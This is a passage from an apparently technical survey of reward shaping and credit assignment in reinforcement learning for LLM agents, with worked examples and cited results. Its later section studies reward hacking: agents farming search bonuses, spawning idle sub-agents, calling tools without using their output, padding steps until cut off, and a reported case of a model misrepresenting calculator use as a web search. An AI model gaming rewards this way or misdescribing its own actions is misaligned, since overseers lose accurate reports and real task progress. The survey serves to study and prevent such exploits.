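Here g sets the steepness, and u is the number of calls divided by the budget B, plus the share of the necessary evidence that the agent did not find. Repeated calls count twice. With g = 1 and all the evidence found, going three calls over budget reduces the reward to 0.62 if the budget is 3 and to 0.85 if it is 10. An agent that guesses correctly without making any calls has found none of the evidence, so u is 1 and it gets the same reward as an agent that finds all the evidence and uses the whole budget.

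Ye and colleagues give failed rollouts partial credit for the evidence they found, but keep it small enough that no failure can score above a success. A fixed cost per step does not guarantee this. With success worth 3 and a cost of 0.10 per step, a success after 35 steps earns −0.5, less than stopping immediately would.

### Costs that saved effort

Most of these costs led agents to use fewer steps, tool calls or tokens, but did not make them more successful. Wang, Qian and colleagues report that OTC cut tool calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy, and raised tool productivity, the number of correct answers per call, by up to 215.4%. The productivity figure adds little, because if accuracy stays the same and calls fall by 68.3%, each call yields 1/0.317 = 3.15 times as many correct answers, an increase of 215%.

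Ye and colleagues retested OTC on GAIA with models of three sizes, alongside their own method. Their method lets the user choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt, and the reward penalizes each tool call more under the low tag.

| Model | Untrained | OTC | Ye and colleagues, low effort | Ye and colleagues, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
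| 9B | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27B | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

OTC used 39–50% fewer calls than the untrained model, and its success rates were within a percentage point of that model's. The comparison does not include a model trained on success alone, so it cannot show how much the penalty on calls lowered the success rate.

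For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort on GAIA, 58.5% of the reduction in calls came from rollouts that would otherwise have run to the 20-call limit, and almost all rollouts that reached the limit had failed. The judge still rated 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

The costs reduced success more on questions that need only about two searches, which leave less waste to remove. On HotpotQA, a set of such questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6% with OTC, while the low-effort version of the other method reached 44.8%. But on 2Wiki, a similar set, the other method lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort.

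*AdaTIR* (2026) also reports that OTC loses accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. Its own cost depends on the problem's difficulty. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, it reduced tool calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 points over its baseline. The comparison with OTC is uneven because OTC was tested with up to three tool calls per problem and *AdaTIR* with only one.

Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic cost because FrogNano's reasoning grew longer over successive rounds of training, which made each round more expensive, and because checkpoints that wrote very long rollouts were harder to improve. From the third of five rounds, the cost limited this growth without a noticeable loss in performance. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, rose from 53.1% after the second round to 61.5% after the fifth. Each round also added new training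 tasks, so the cost may not have contributed to the gain.

### Costs that raised success

Zhou and colleagues report the clearest case of a cost that improved accuracy. Their agent decides whether a scientific paper's figures and tables support a claim, and has tools that read table rows, extract chart values or enlarge part of an image. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with and without the tool-economy coefficient and kept the other reward terms the same.

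| | Without the coefficient | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SciVer | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.5% | 78.6% |
| Tool calls per claim | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Tokens per response | 2,760 | 1,362 |

A shorter response leaves less room for irrelevant tool output to mislead the model. The length limit may also have contributed, because training capped responses at 4,096 tokens and penalized those above 3,328. Responses averaged 2,760 tokens, so some probably incurred the penalty or reached the cap. Zhou and colleagues tested both versions with a prompt that encouraged tool use, which gives an agent that overuses tools more chance to do so.

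The evidence from the chemistry agent is weaker. With both costs, it solved 53.3% of 190 test molecules on the first attempt. Without the depth cost it solved 51.2%, and without the cost on prediction calls it solved 50.8%. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of about 2.6 points across repeated evaluations of each weaker version. When the agent could retry until it had used 500 prediction calls, the depth cost had a clearer effect, raising success from 81.3% to 85.1%. Without it, successful searches often ran to the maximum depth of 30, which used up calls on long routes. Doubling both costs lowered first-attempt success to 48.3%. Zhu, Gan and colleagues did not train a version without either cost, so the combined effect is unknown.

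On GAIA, the 27-billion-parameter model at low effort scored 6.1 points higher than the untrained model. The cost may not have caused this gain, because the training also gave partial credit for evidence and added a known successful rollout to every group.

### When the agent stops working

Baronio and colleagues added a length penalty in one run with a 14-billion-parameter model. After 10 training steps, the model no longer wrote any reasoning before its programs, and the training reward collapsed. In their main run, which used a 32-billion-parameter model and no length penalty, responses shortened at first and then grew as the model attempted more sophisticated programs, so they raised the limit from 16,000 to 22,000 tokens. The task therefore seems to need long reasoning, and a penalty on length alone removes useful reasoning along with padding. The smaller model probably also had fewer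 correct programs to learn from, which would make short responses an easier way to gain reward.

OTC collapsed in a similar way in the 27-billion-parameter run that Ye and colleagues report. After 300 updates, the agent made 0.01 tool calls per rollout, so they took the GAIA figures for that model from an earlier checkpoint. The formula helps explain why the agent did not recover. Once some rollouts answer correctly without tools, n* is 0 and any correct rollout that uses a tool earns less. When no rollout in a group uses tools, the coefficient is the same for all of them and gives the agent no incentive to resume using tools. Ye and colleagues add a known successful rollout to each group, which counteracts this by raising the group's mean reward when all the others fail. Their own agents kept using tools at all three sizes.

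Another remedy is to train the agent to solve tasks first and to use fewer tools later. Yan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Act Wisely* by keeping accuracy and efficiency as separate objectives. Their model, Metis, made far fewer tool calls and also became more accurate. FrogNano also introduces its cost late in training, although Kim and colleagues did this to control expense.

### A bonus for finishing early

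A reward for speed can also leave the agent active but make it worse at unfamiliar tasks. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on security tasks that a program can check automatically. Success earns 1 and failure −1. They tested two additions, both with a success gate:

round bonus = 1 − (steps used)/20

latency bonus = 0.1 × (1 − (time used)/(reference time))

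Neither bonus can fall below zero, and the 0.05 penalty for an invalid tool call applies at most once per rollout, so every success scores above every failure. Normann and colleagues trained one model with each combination for 1,000 updates and tested it every 100 updates on 100 attempts at unseen tasks.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, success within 5 steps | Best checkpoint, success within 20 steps | Final checkpoint, success within 20 steps |
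|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With latency bonus | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

At their best checkpoints, the four models were about equally successful within 20 steps, and the round bonus had made its agent much faster. By the end of training, the round bonus had lowered success by 8 points, whether added to the plain reward or to the latency bonus, though success on the training tasks stayed high throughout. Normann and colleagues suggest that the round bonus taught the agent to try familiar solutions before looking for evidence that they applied, which works on training tasks but transfers poorly to new ones.

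Each 8-point drop has a standard error of 5 to 6 points from the choice of test attempts. Together, the two drops are about twice their standard error, and chance differences between training runs add to the uncertainty. The comparison also does not show that basing a bonus on time works better than basing it on steps, because the round bonus could add up to 1 to the reward and the latency bonus only 0.1, and Normann and colleagues did not try other weights. A round bonus a tenth as large might have done less harm.

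## How the added terms enter the policy update

The same bonus can have different effects depending on how the training program turns rewards into advantages. The program can add all the terms into one score per rollout, compute a return for each step, or normalize each term separately before combining them.

### One score per rollout or one per step

Suppose an agent in WebShop opens the right product page at step 2, goes back to an earlier search at step 3, reopens the page at step 4 and buys the right sneakers at step 5. It earns 0.2 for finding the page, loses 0.1 for the repeated search and earns 1 for success.

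| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| One score per rollout | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Return from each step, γ = 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the whole rollout gets one score, the penalty for the repeated search lowers the credit for the purchase as much as the credit for the search. If each step gets its own return instead, the repeated search has the lowest one, because its return includes the penalty but not the earlier reward for finding the page.

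Xie and colleagues normalize step returns across all steps of all rollouts of the same task, which compares steps at different stages, with different amounts of reward still to come. If every rollout earned 0.2 at each of five steps and nothing else, the returns would be 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The advantages would run from +1.41 for the first step to −1.41 for the last, although the last step completes the task. This distortion averages out over many rollouts, because it applies to whatever action the agent takes at that stage, but it adds noise in a small group. When some rollouts fail, a large reward for success makes the distortion relatively small. Long rollouts also have more weight in the mean, since one failure of 50 steps contributes as many returns as five successes of 10 steps.

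### Comparing steps taken from the same state

GiGPO avoids comparing early steps with late ones. Rollouts of the same task often pass through the same page or room. The program finds identical states across the group, collects the steps taken from each one, and computes:

step advantage = return from this step − mean return of all steps taken from the same state

One version also divides by the standard deviation of these returns, which use a discount factor of 0.95. The program then adds the step advantage to the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole rollout, with equal weight.

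*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* illustrates this with a page of search results in WebShop. In one rollout the agent clicks the wrong product, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In another it goes to the next page of results and fails. If success earns 10 and the purchase comes one step after the right click, the comparison looks like this:

| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage, without division |
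|---|---|---|
| Click the right product | 9.5 | +3.5 |
| Click the wrong product, then recover | 8.6 | +2.5 |
| Go to the next page and fail | 0 | −6.0 |

The ranking is sensible, but the wrong click still gets a positive advantage because the agent later succeeded and the detour added only two steps of discounting. The click's advantage turns negative only when the average return from that page rises above 8.6.

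Across three training runs, GiGPO with division raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success to 86.7% on ALFWorld and 65.0% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 13 points on ALFWorld and 7 on WebShop. The extra computation took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. Removing either the rollout advantage or the step advantage lowered success, so comparing steps complements comparing whole rollouts.

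GiGPO depends on finding steps with matching states, and a step without a match has a step advantage of zero. In *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that 36% of ALFWorld steps had no match at training iteration 40, and 30% still had none at iteration 120. They instead compare each step with others, weighting each by how similar the text of its state is. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agent reached 90.6%, against 85.2% for GiGPO in their runs, but they also changed how strongly successes and failures count, so similarity accounts for only part of the gain.

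An exact match can also be misleading because the same state description can cover attempts that have made different progress, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. An agent at the microwave with a potato and one still looking for a potato may get the same description of the microwave, but they should do different things next.

### When a small term weighs as much as success

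Suppose success earns 3, progress rewards add 0.5, and each step costs 0.01. Four successful rollouts of 16, 17, 18 and 19 steps then score 3.34, 3.33, 3.32 and 3.31. Their mean is 3.325 and their standard deviation is about 0.011. GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so these small differences become large advantages.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages | Without division |
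|---|---|---|---|
| Four successes, 16 to 19 steps | 3.34, 3.33, 3.32, 3.31 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0.015, 0.005, −0.005, −0.015 |
| Four successes, two of them one step longer | 3.34, 3.34, 3.33, 3.33 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.005, 0.005, −0.005, −0.005 |
| Two plain successes, two failures | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

Saving one step in the second group has exactly the same effect on the advantages as succeeding in the third group. The slowest success in the first group gets an advantage of −1.34, so the update pushes its probability down more strongly than that of either failure in the third.

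A smaller cost would not help, because the division cancels its size, as it does for error penalties when every rollout fails. If every rollout succeeds and the scores differ only by a cost of c for each of T steps, the advantage is:

Aᵢ = −(Tᵢ − mean T) / (standard deviation of T)

Costs of 0.01 and 0.0001 per step therefore produce the same update. *APR* (2026) derives this for a penalty on the length of mathematical answers. The updates differ only through the tiny constant that programs add to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero.

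In a group with both successes and failures, the same cost barely affects the advantages. With rewards of 3.34, 3.31, 0.34 and 0.31, the standard deviation is about 1.5, so the 0.03 gap between the two successes becomes a difference of 0.02 in advantage. In the group of four successes, a 0.03 gap became a difference of 2.68, which is 134 times as large.

A step cost has more influence as the agent improves. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain only successes. These groups have no effect under pass-or-fail reward, but with a step cost, each one pushes the agent towards shorter rollouts about as strongly as a mixed group pushes it towards success. A small step cost intended to break ties between successes may therefore end up training the agent mostly to take fewer steps.

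### Filtering, capping and leaving out the division

Kim and colleagues filter out groups with equal outcomes based on the raw task reward, before adding the length penalty. Filtering on the shaped reward would keep a group of eight successes, because the length penalty makes their rewards differ slightly. In the remaining groups, Kim and colleagues still divide the shaped rewards by their standard deviation, but most of that deviation comes from the difference between success and failure.

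Some correct rollouts can still get a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts succeed, success earns 1, and only successes pay a cost of 0.01 per step. Six successes take 10 steps and one takes 30. The long success scores 0.70, below the group mean of 0.76, and gets an advantage of −0.21. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid when nearly every answer is correct, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. It proposes choosing the penalty's strength so that a correct answer of average length does not get a negative advantage, though longer ones still can.

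Kim and colleagues match FrogNano's tasks to the agent's current ability, so discarding the groups in which every rollout failed does little harm there. On harder tasks, discarding these groups loses the comparisons between failed rollouts that progress rewards could provide. A designer who needs those comparisons could discard only the groups in which every rollout succeeded.

Another approach is to keep the total of the added terms below the smallest possible difference in task reward. In *MEMCOMPOSER*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model to choose which records of past tasks a customer-service agent should read. The agent attempts the task eight times with each selection, so the success rate changes in steps of 1/8, or 0.125. In two of the three domains, each selected record lowers the reward by 0.01. A selection can contain at most ten records, so the total penalty is at most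 0.1, which is less than the gain from one extra success.

The cap does not cover a separate penalty of 0.05 for leaving out the reasoning section, and together the two penalties can reach 0.15. As a result, a selection of ten records without reasoning that succeeds five times out of eight scores 0.475, while an empty selection with reasoning that succeeds only four times out of eight scores 0.5. To prevent this, the cap has to cover the sum of all the terms that can occur together.

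Even a correct cap only fixes the order of rollouts in a group. If all the rollouts have the same outcome, division still cancels the size of the penalty. Xie, Xu and colleagues therefore also filter groups by task outcome and leave out the division. Caps are also harder to use with fine-grained partial credit. If the task reward is the share of 200 tests passed, each test is worth 0.005, so the penalties would have to total less than 0.005 to never outweigh one test.

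Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation keeps every term at the scale the designer chose. In the earlier table, the advantages for four successes shrink to between −0.015 and 0.015. But it also shrinks useful small terms. If progress rewards distinguish failures by 0.1 and success earns 10, groups without a success contribute little more than they would under pass-or-fail reward. A rare success also loses some of its extra influence. When success earns 1 and failure 0, one success among eight gets an advantage of 0.875 instead of 2.65, while a success in an evenly split group gets 0.5 instead of 1.

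Removing the division has had small effects on overall performance in tests. With the smaller model, GiGPO scored 86.1% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop without the division, compared with 86.7% and 65.0% with it, and the runs varied by several points. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics without the division or the usual adjustment for length scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. Neither test included a step cost, so they provide little evidence about the case in which the division is most harmful.

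### Normalizing each term separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalize each term within the group before adding them:

Aᵢ = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean₁)/sd₁ + w₂ × (r₂ᵢ − mean₂)/sd₂ + …

Here r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the separate rewards for rollout i, and w₁ and w₂ are weights. A final step standardizes the results across the whole batch of tasks, so that adding more terms does not make the updates larger.

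Their reason is that a single total can hide differences. Take two rollouts and two pass-or-fail criteria, such as correct format and a correct tool call. If one rollout meets neither criterion and the other meets one, GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1. It gives the same values if the other rollout meets both. With two rollouts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Separate normalization gives −2 and +2 when the better rollout meets both criteria. (Liu, Dong and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, so their own figures are 0.71 and 1.41.)

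Suppose three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one criterion and 0, 0, 1 on the other. With equal weights, GRPO gives no signal because all three totals are 1, and separate normalization gives none because each rollout's two normalized scores cancel. The paper claims that separate normalization helps in this case, but with equal weights it does not.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with four rollouts per question and five training runs per method.

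| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Separate normalization | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The model trained without division never produced the correct format, which Liu and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Scale may have contributed, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When all four rollouts are equally correct, division gives the otherwise small format reward a strong influence on the update.

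The gains from separate normalization come mostly from tasks with a single exchange. On the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, accuracy was 2.5% with separate normalization and 2.0% with GRPO. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the method to train a search agent. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 4,000 tokens. Both methods made overlong answers rare, but only GRPO substantially reduced accuracy. The model solved 29.8% of AIME 2024 problems before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after separate normalization.

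For step costs, separate normalization can worsen the problem because it magnifies small terms in every group, not just those with equal outcomes. In the next example, success adds 3 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and both weights are 1.

| Rollout | GRPO on the total | Each term normalized separately |
|---|---|---|
| Success in 40 steps | 0.96 | −0.35 |
| Success in 30 steps | 1.04 | 0.42 |
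| Failure after 10 steps | −1.00 | −0.04 |
| Failure after 10 steps | −1.00 | −0.04 |

The slower success now ranks below both failures. The designer's choice of 0.01 no longer has any effect, so the weights have to restore the balance. Liu and colleagues found weights unreliable for this. When they lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers hardly changed.

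Gating the length reward on success, so that only correct answers could earn it, worked better. With separate normalization, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long. The gated term has to be a bonus for this to work. If a cost applies only to successes, the normalized cost still favours the failures, and the 40-step success in the table stays last.

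### Which steps should get the credit?

Giving each step its own credit can leave out steps that matter, even though it seems better than giving every step the same amount. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coverage, Not Targeting* on the shop tasks of tau2-bench, a successor to tau-bench. They used tasks that a program can judge entirely from the final state of the company's database. Partial credit is the share of required database changes that the agent made.

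Each of five runs collected one batch of rollouts from a 14-billion-parameter model and trained several copies of the model on that batch, with one policy update per copy. The copies differed only in their reward and in which steps received the credit. In the "every step" version, each step gets the rollout's full advantage, as in ordinary GRPO. The "progress steps" version divides the rollout's advantage among the steps that moved the database towards the correct state. A control version assigns the same shares to randomly chosen steps.

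| Reward and placement of credit | Share of required changes made | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 | 36.7% |
| Pass or fail, every step | 0.484 | 35.1% |
| Partial credit, every step | 0.563 | 40.3% |
| Partial credit, progress steps | 0.510 | 34.0% |
| Partial credit, random steps (four runs) | 0.513 | |

Credit on progress steps scored 0.499 on the four runs that included the random version, so knowing where progress occurred brought no measurable benefit. Credit on every step beat credit on progress steps in all five runs.

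Partial credit outperformed pass-or-fail reward by 0.079, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.009 to 0.149. A cruder three-level score did almost as well, at 0.560. Most of the benefit probably came from more informative groups. Rewards differed within about 65% of groups under pass or fail and about 90% under partial credit.

The finding that pass-or-fail reward made the model worse is less secure. When Zhou, Jiang and colleagues retested the same trained models on the same tasks, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. Comparing versions within one batch of tests removes much of this noise, but the average drop of 0.038 is still small compared with these changes. The result of one update is also weak evidence about a full training run. In the GiGPO experiments, 150 iterations of GRPO with a reward for task success and a small penalty for invalid actions raised a model's success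 rate from 4.1% to 72.8%.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues explain the result by the fact that the checker measures progress on only a small part of the task. To exchange an item, the agent must look up the customer, retrieve the order and find the replacement before it changes the database. Success takes a sequence of 5 to 8 tool calls, but in 98% of rollouts all the measurable progress came at a single step, the final change. The lookups receive no credit for progress, although the final call needs the order and product numbers they return. Credit on the progress step therefore trains only one call in the sequence, as does credit on a random step, while credit on every step trains them all.

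In a simulation of a 12-step task, targeted credit beat equal credit only when the checker could register more than about 81% of the necessary steps. Experiments with a real model did not reproduce this switch. Targeted credit did no better than equal credit, even when the training program had information about which lookups were correct. The real experiments therefore support the claim that narrow credit hurts, but not that targeted credit wins once the checker covers enough steps.

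Narrow credit also lowered success on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a program checks the state after every turn and covers about two of the five or six necessary calls. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, crediting only the covered steps lowered success by 3.6 points compared with crediting every step, and crediting random steps lowered it by 3.4. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-using model from the Llama family, the loss was 4.8 points over 32 runs (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 6.3).

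These comparisons partly confuse the placement of credit with its amount. Giving every step the full advantage hands out more credit in total than dividing one advantage among a few steps. Another experiment with ToolACE-2-8B, over 20 runs, kept the total the same:

| Steps that share the credit | Success compared with sharing it among all steps |
|---|---|
| One step | −4.8 points |
| About three steps that the checker registers | −1.7 points |
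| About three random steps | −0.3 points |
| All tool calls | +1.0 points |

Giving every step the full advantage added another 3.3 points, so the size of the advantage matters as well as which steps receive it. Performance dropped most clearly when one step received all the advantage. Crediting three random steps worked about as well as crediting all of them, perhaps because different parts of the chain receive credit in different rollouts.

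The effect also disappears when the model is too weak. Credit placement made no clear difference for a 4-billion-parameter model, which completed the chain in only 24% of rollouts, compared with about 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The experiment is evidence about where to assign credit, not against progress rewards in general. The best version also used a measure of progress, as partial credit for the whole rollout. The harmful version used a measure that could not detect lookups. A tracker that rewards finding the order and finding the replacement would cover more of the chain of steps. Xie and colleagues' tracker similarly rewards picking up objects and selecting options.

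Step returns also extend credit to earlier steps than the method that failed here. In a smaller test with five runs, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues credited each step in proportion to the total progress made at that step and afterward, so a lookup shared the credit for the database change it made possible. This version scored 2.5 points higher than equal sharing, a difference within the noise, and 4.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 8.7) than crediting only the steps that the checker registered.

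## How agents exploit shaped rewards, and what prevents it

An agent can learn to earn more from an added reward term without completing more tasks. This is reward hacking, or earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The total reward can hide it, because gains on the added term offset losses on the task. Plotting the task outcome separately from each added term shows when a term rises but the outcome doesn't improve.

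### Farming a repeatable bonus

Potential-based shaping prevents an agent from gaining extra reward by repeating a loop, such as picking up and dropping a potato. But many bonuses reward actions that can't be undone, such as searching, and an agent can collect those bonuses as often as the rules allow.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to compare two long answers to a question and choose the better one. The agent can look up evidence in Wikipedia, research papers and medical abstracts. It earns 1 for the right choice and up to 0.5 more for selecting the right tools. The tool reward has a success gate, so it counts only if the choice is right. In one ablation, they removed the gate. The ranges they give for the two versions imply these totals:

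| Choice and tools | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choice, right tools | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right choice, wrong tools | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong choice, right tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong choice, wrong tools | 0 | −0.5 |

Without the gate, the agent earns as much for a wrong choice made with the right tools as for a right choice made with the wrong ones. It began to search excessively in both training and testing. Hu, Shi and colleagues do not report how many searches it made. The ungated version also added a negative score for wrong tools, so the ablation changed two things at once. Removing the tool reward altogether caused the opposite problem, which they call lazy searching. The agent avoided its tools, wrote shorter responses and chose the better answer less often.

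*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a similar exploit in a model that delegates work. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, can create sub-agents that work on parts of a task in parallel. The Kimi Team reward it for creating them, because it can otherwise settle into doing everything itself. But it can collect this reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the work usefully. A second added reward, for the share of sub-agents that finish their subtasks, makes this harder but probably not impossible, because sub-agents would also finish trivial subtasks.

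The Kimi Team also limit each rollout by its critical steps. For each stage, these are the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose a stage needs 60 steps of searching. If one sub-agent does all of it, the stage takes 61 critical steps, including one by the orchestrator. If four sub-agents do 15 steps each, it takes 16. Creating ten more sub-agents that sit idle leaves the count at 16. The limit therefore favours parallel work that saves time, unlike the bonus, which favours the number of sub-agents.

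### Calling a tool without using the result

An agent can also perform a rewarded action only to collect the reward. *ParaVT* (2026) trains models to use tools on video. In an early run without a specific reward for tool use, the average number of tool calls fell from 2.5 to zero by training step 7. With a penalty for skipping the tools, the model kept calling them, but its score for correct format stayed low.

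*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies research agents that answer questions by searching. It defines tool-call hacking as earning high reward for well-formed calls and correct answers without basing the reasoning on what the tools return. This is more likely with search than with code execution, because a wrong calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, while an agent that ignores its search results may still answer correctly from memory.

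Ma and colleagues retrained an agent, DeepResearcher, with an extra tool. The reward covered only format and correct answers. In tests, 94.6% of the agent's calls went to web search and 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages that a search finds. Ma and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, but web search might be the most useful tool. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets, so the extra tool did not help much.

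Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's reply with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information, then continued. They report that this happened consistently across questions, but they show only one example and give no rate.

Similar behaviour has reached a public product. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents the action as a web search. This first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the GPT-5 releases that OpenAI studied. Rewarding a model for using the browser, regardless of what it did there, would encourage this behaviour.

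The behaviour also continued after that release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in ChatGPT. They had forecast 1.7 per 100,000 by having the new model answer messages from earlier conversations. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the simulation and the real system. An exploit of a tool may therefore look rare in a test environment that does not reproduce the tool faithfully. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card includes a test for this behaviour, which it classes as deceptive.

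### A video editor that ran out of steps

Actions that help with a task can also do harm when a reward makes the agent repeat them until no steps remain. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured this while training a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers. There are four types of task:

- Content Selection: choose which shots to use.
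- Narrative Sequencing: put shuffled shots in order.
- Rough Cut: decide where each shot starts and ends.
- Fine Cut: add dialogue, music and transitions, and produce the finished video.

The agent has up to 100 steps, and each step can include several tool calls. Its edit gets an outcome score from 0 to 1. For the first two task types, a program compares the edit with the released trailer. Rough Cut combines this kind of comparison with a language model's judgment, and Fine Cut uses only the model's judgment.

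A different language model scores every step to produce the process reward. A step gets +1 for new relevant information, a verified correction or a useful edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or blatant repetition. The training program averages three such judgments, then compares the result with the scores at the same step number in the other rollouts of the task:

step advantage = outcome advantage of the rollout + λ × (step score − mean) / standard deviation

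Zhao and colleagues trained one agent on the outcome only, with λ = 0, and another with λ fixed at 0.5. For a third, λ stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then fell to zero by update 30:

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

Here u is the update number. The weight falls quickly at first, reaching 0.0625, an eighth of its starting value, by update 25. All three agents trained for 50 updates. The table gives their average scores over four attempts at each of 81 tasks, taken from films not used in training.

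| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Overall | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

(The 0.46 follows from the overall average and the other three scores.)

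With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising during training, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The final agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on everything except Fine Cut. On Content Selection it scored below the untrained model, at about the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot.

The agents' behaviour in the tests shows what went wrong:

| Per rollout | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Decayed weight |
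|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
| Share cut off by a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The agent with the fixed weight looked at more footage, reasoned longer and corrected itself more often, but it often reached a limit before it gave a result. If every rollout that reached a limit scored 0, the others averaged 0.60, well above the outcome-only agent's 0.413. Unfinished rollouts could therefore explain the whole drop in score, although the rollouts that finished may also have had easier tasks.

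The scoring rule may explain why finishing became rare, since a closing message that only reports the finished work would score 0. Suppose one of eight rollouts ends at step 30 with such a message, while the other seven inspect new footage and score +1. The process term then gives the closing message −1.24 and each inspection +0.18. Even if the finished edit were one standard deviation better than the group's average, which adds 1, the update would still discourage ending there. The repetition penalty offers little protection because it applies only when the same command gives the same result three times in a row. An agent can avoid it by looking at a slightly different frame each time.

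Even with a fixed weight, the process reward helped on Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because Fine Cut rollouts contain a more even mixture of good and bad steps. The judge labelled 36% of the untrained model's Fine Cut steps as negative and 17% as positive, while in the other task types 9–12% were negative. An outcome-only reward gives all these steps the same advantage. But the same judge also supplies the process reward, so its labels are not independent evidence that the reward identified the right steps.

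Decaying the weight kept the gain on Fine Cut and removed most of the losses elsewhere. Compared with outcome-only training, it added 0.092 on Fine Cut and 0.052 on Narrative Sequencing, while the other two scores fell slightly. The evidence has several weaknesses. Each setting had one training run, and the decayed run continued from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20. Zhao and colleagues chose the decay period after seeing the fixed run's reward curves. The largest gain is on the only task type scored entirely by a language model. A different model judged the steps, but both are Gemini models and may share some preferences.

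Zhao and colleagues also tested a denser signal that uses no reward. The agent learned to match, token by token, the predictions of a frozen copy of itself that saw extra information. When the copy saw reference answers, the agent's overall score was 0.277, about the same as the untrained model's. When the copy saw suggestions for each step, the agent's score fell to 0.044.

### What a success gate costs

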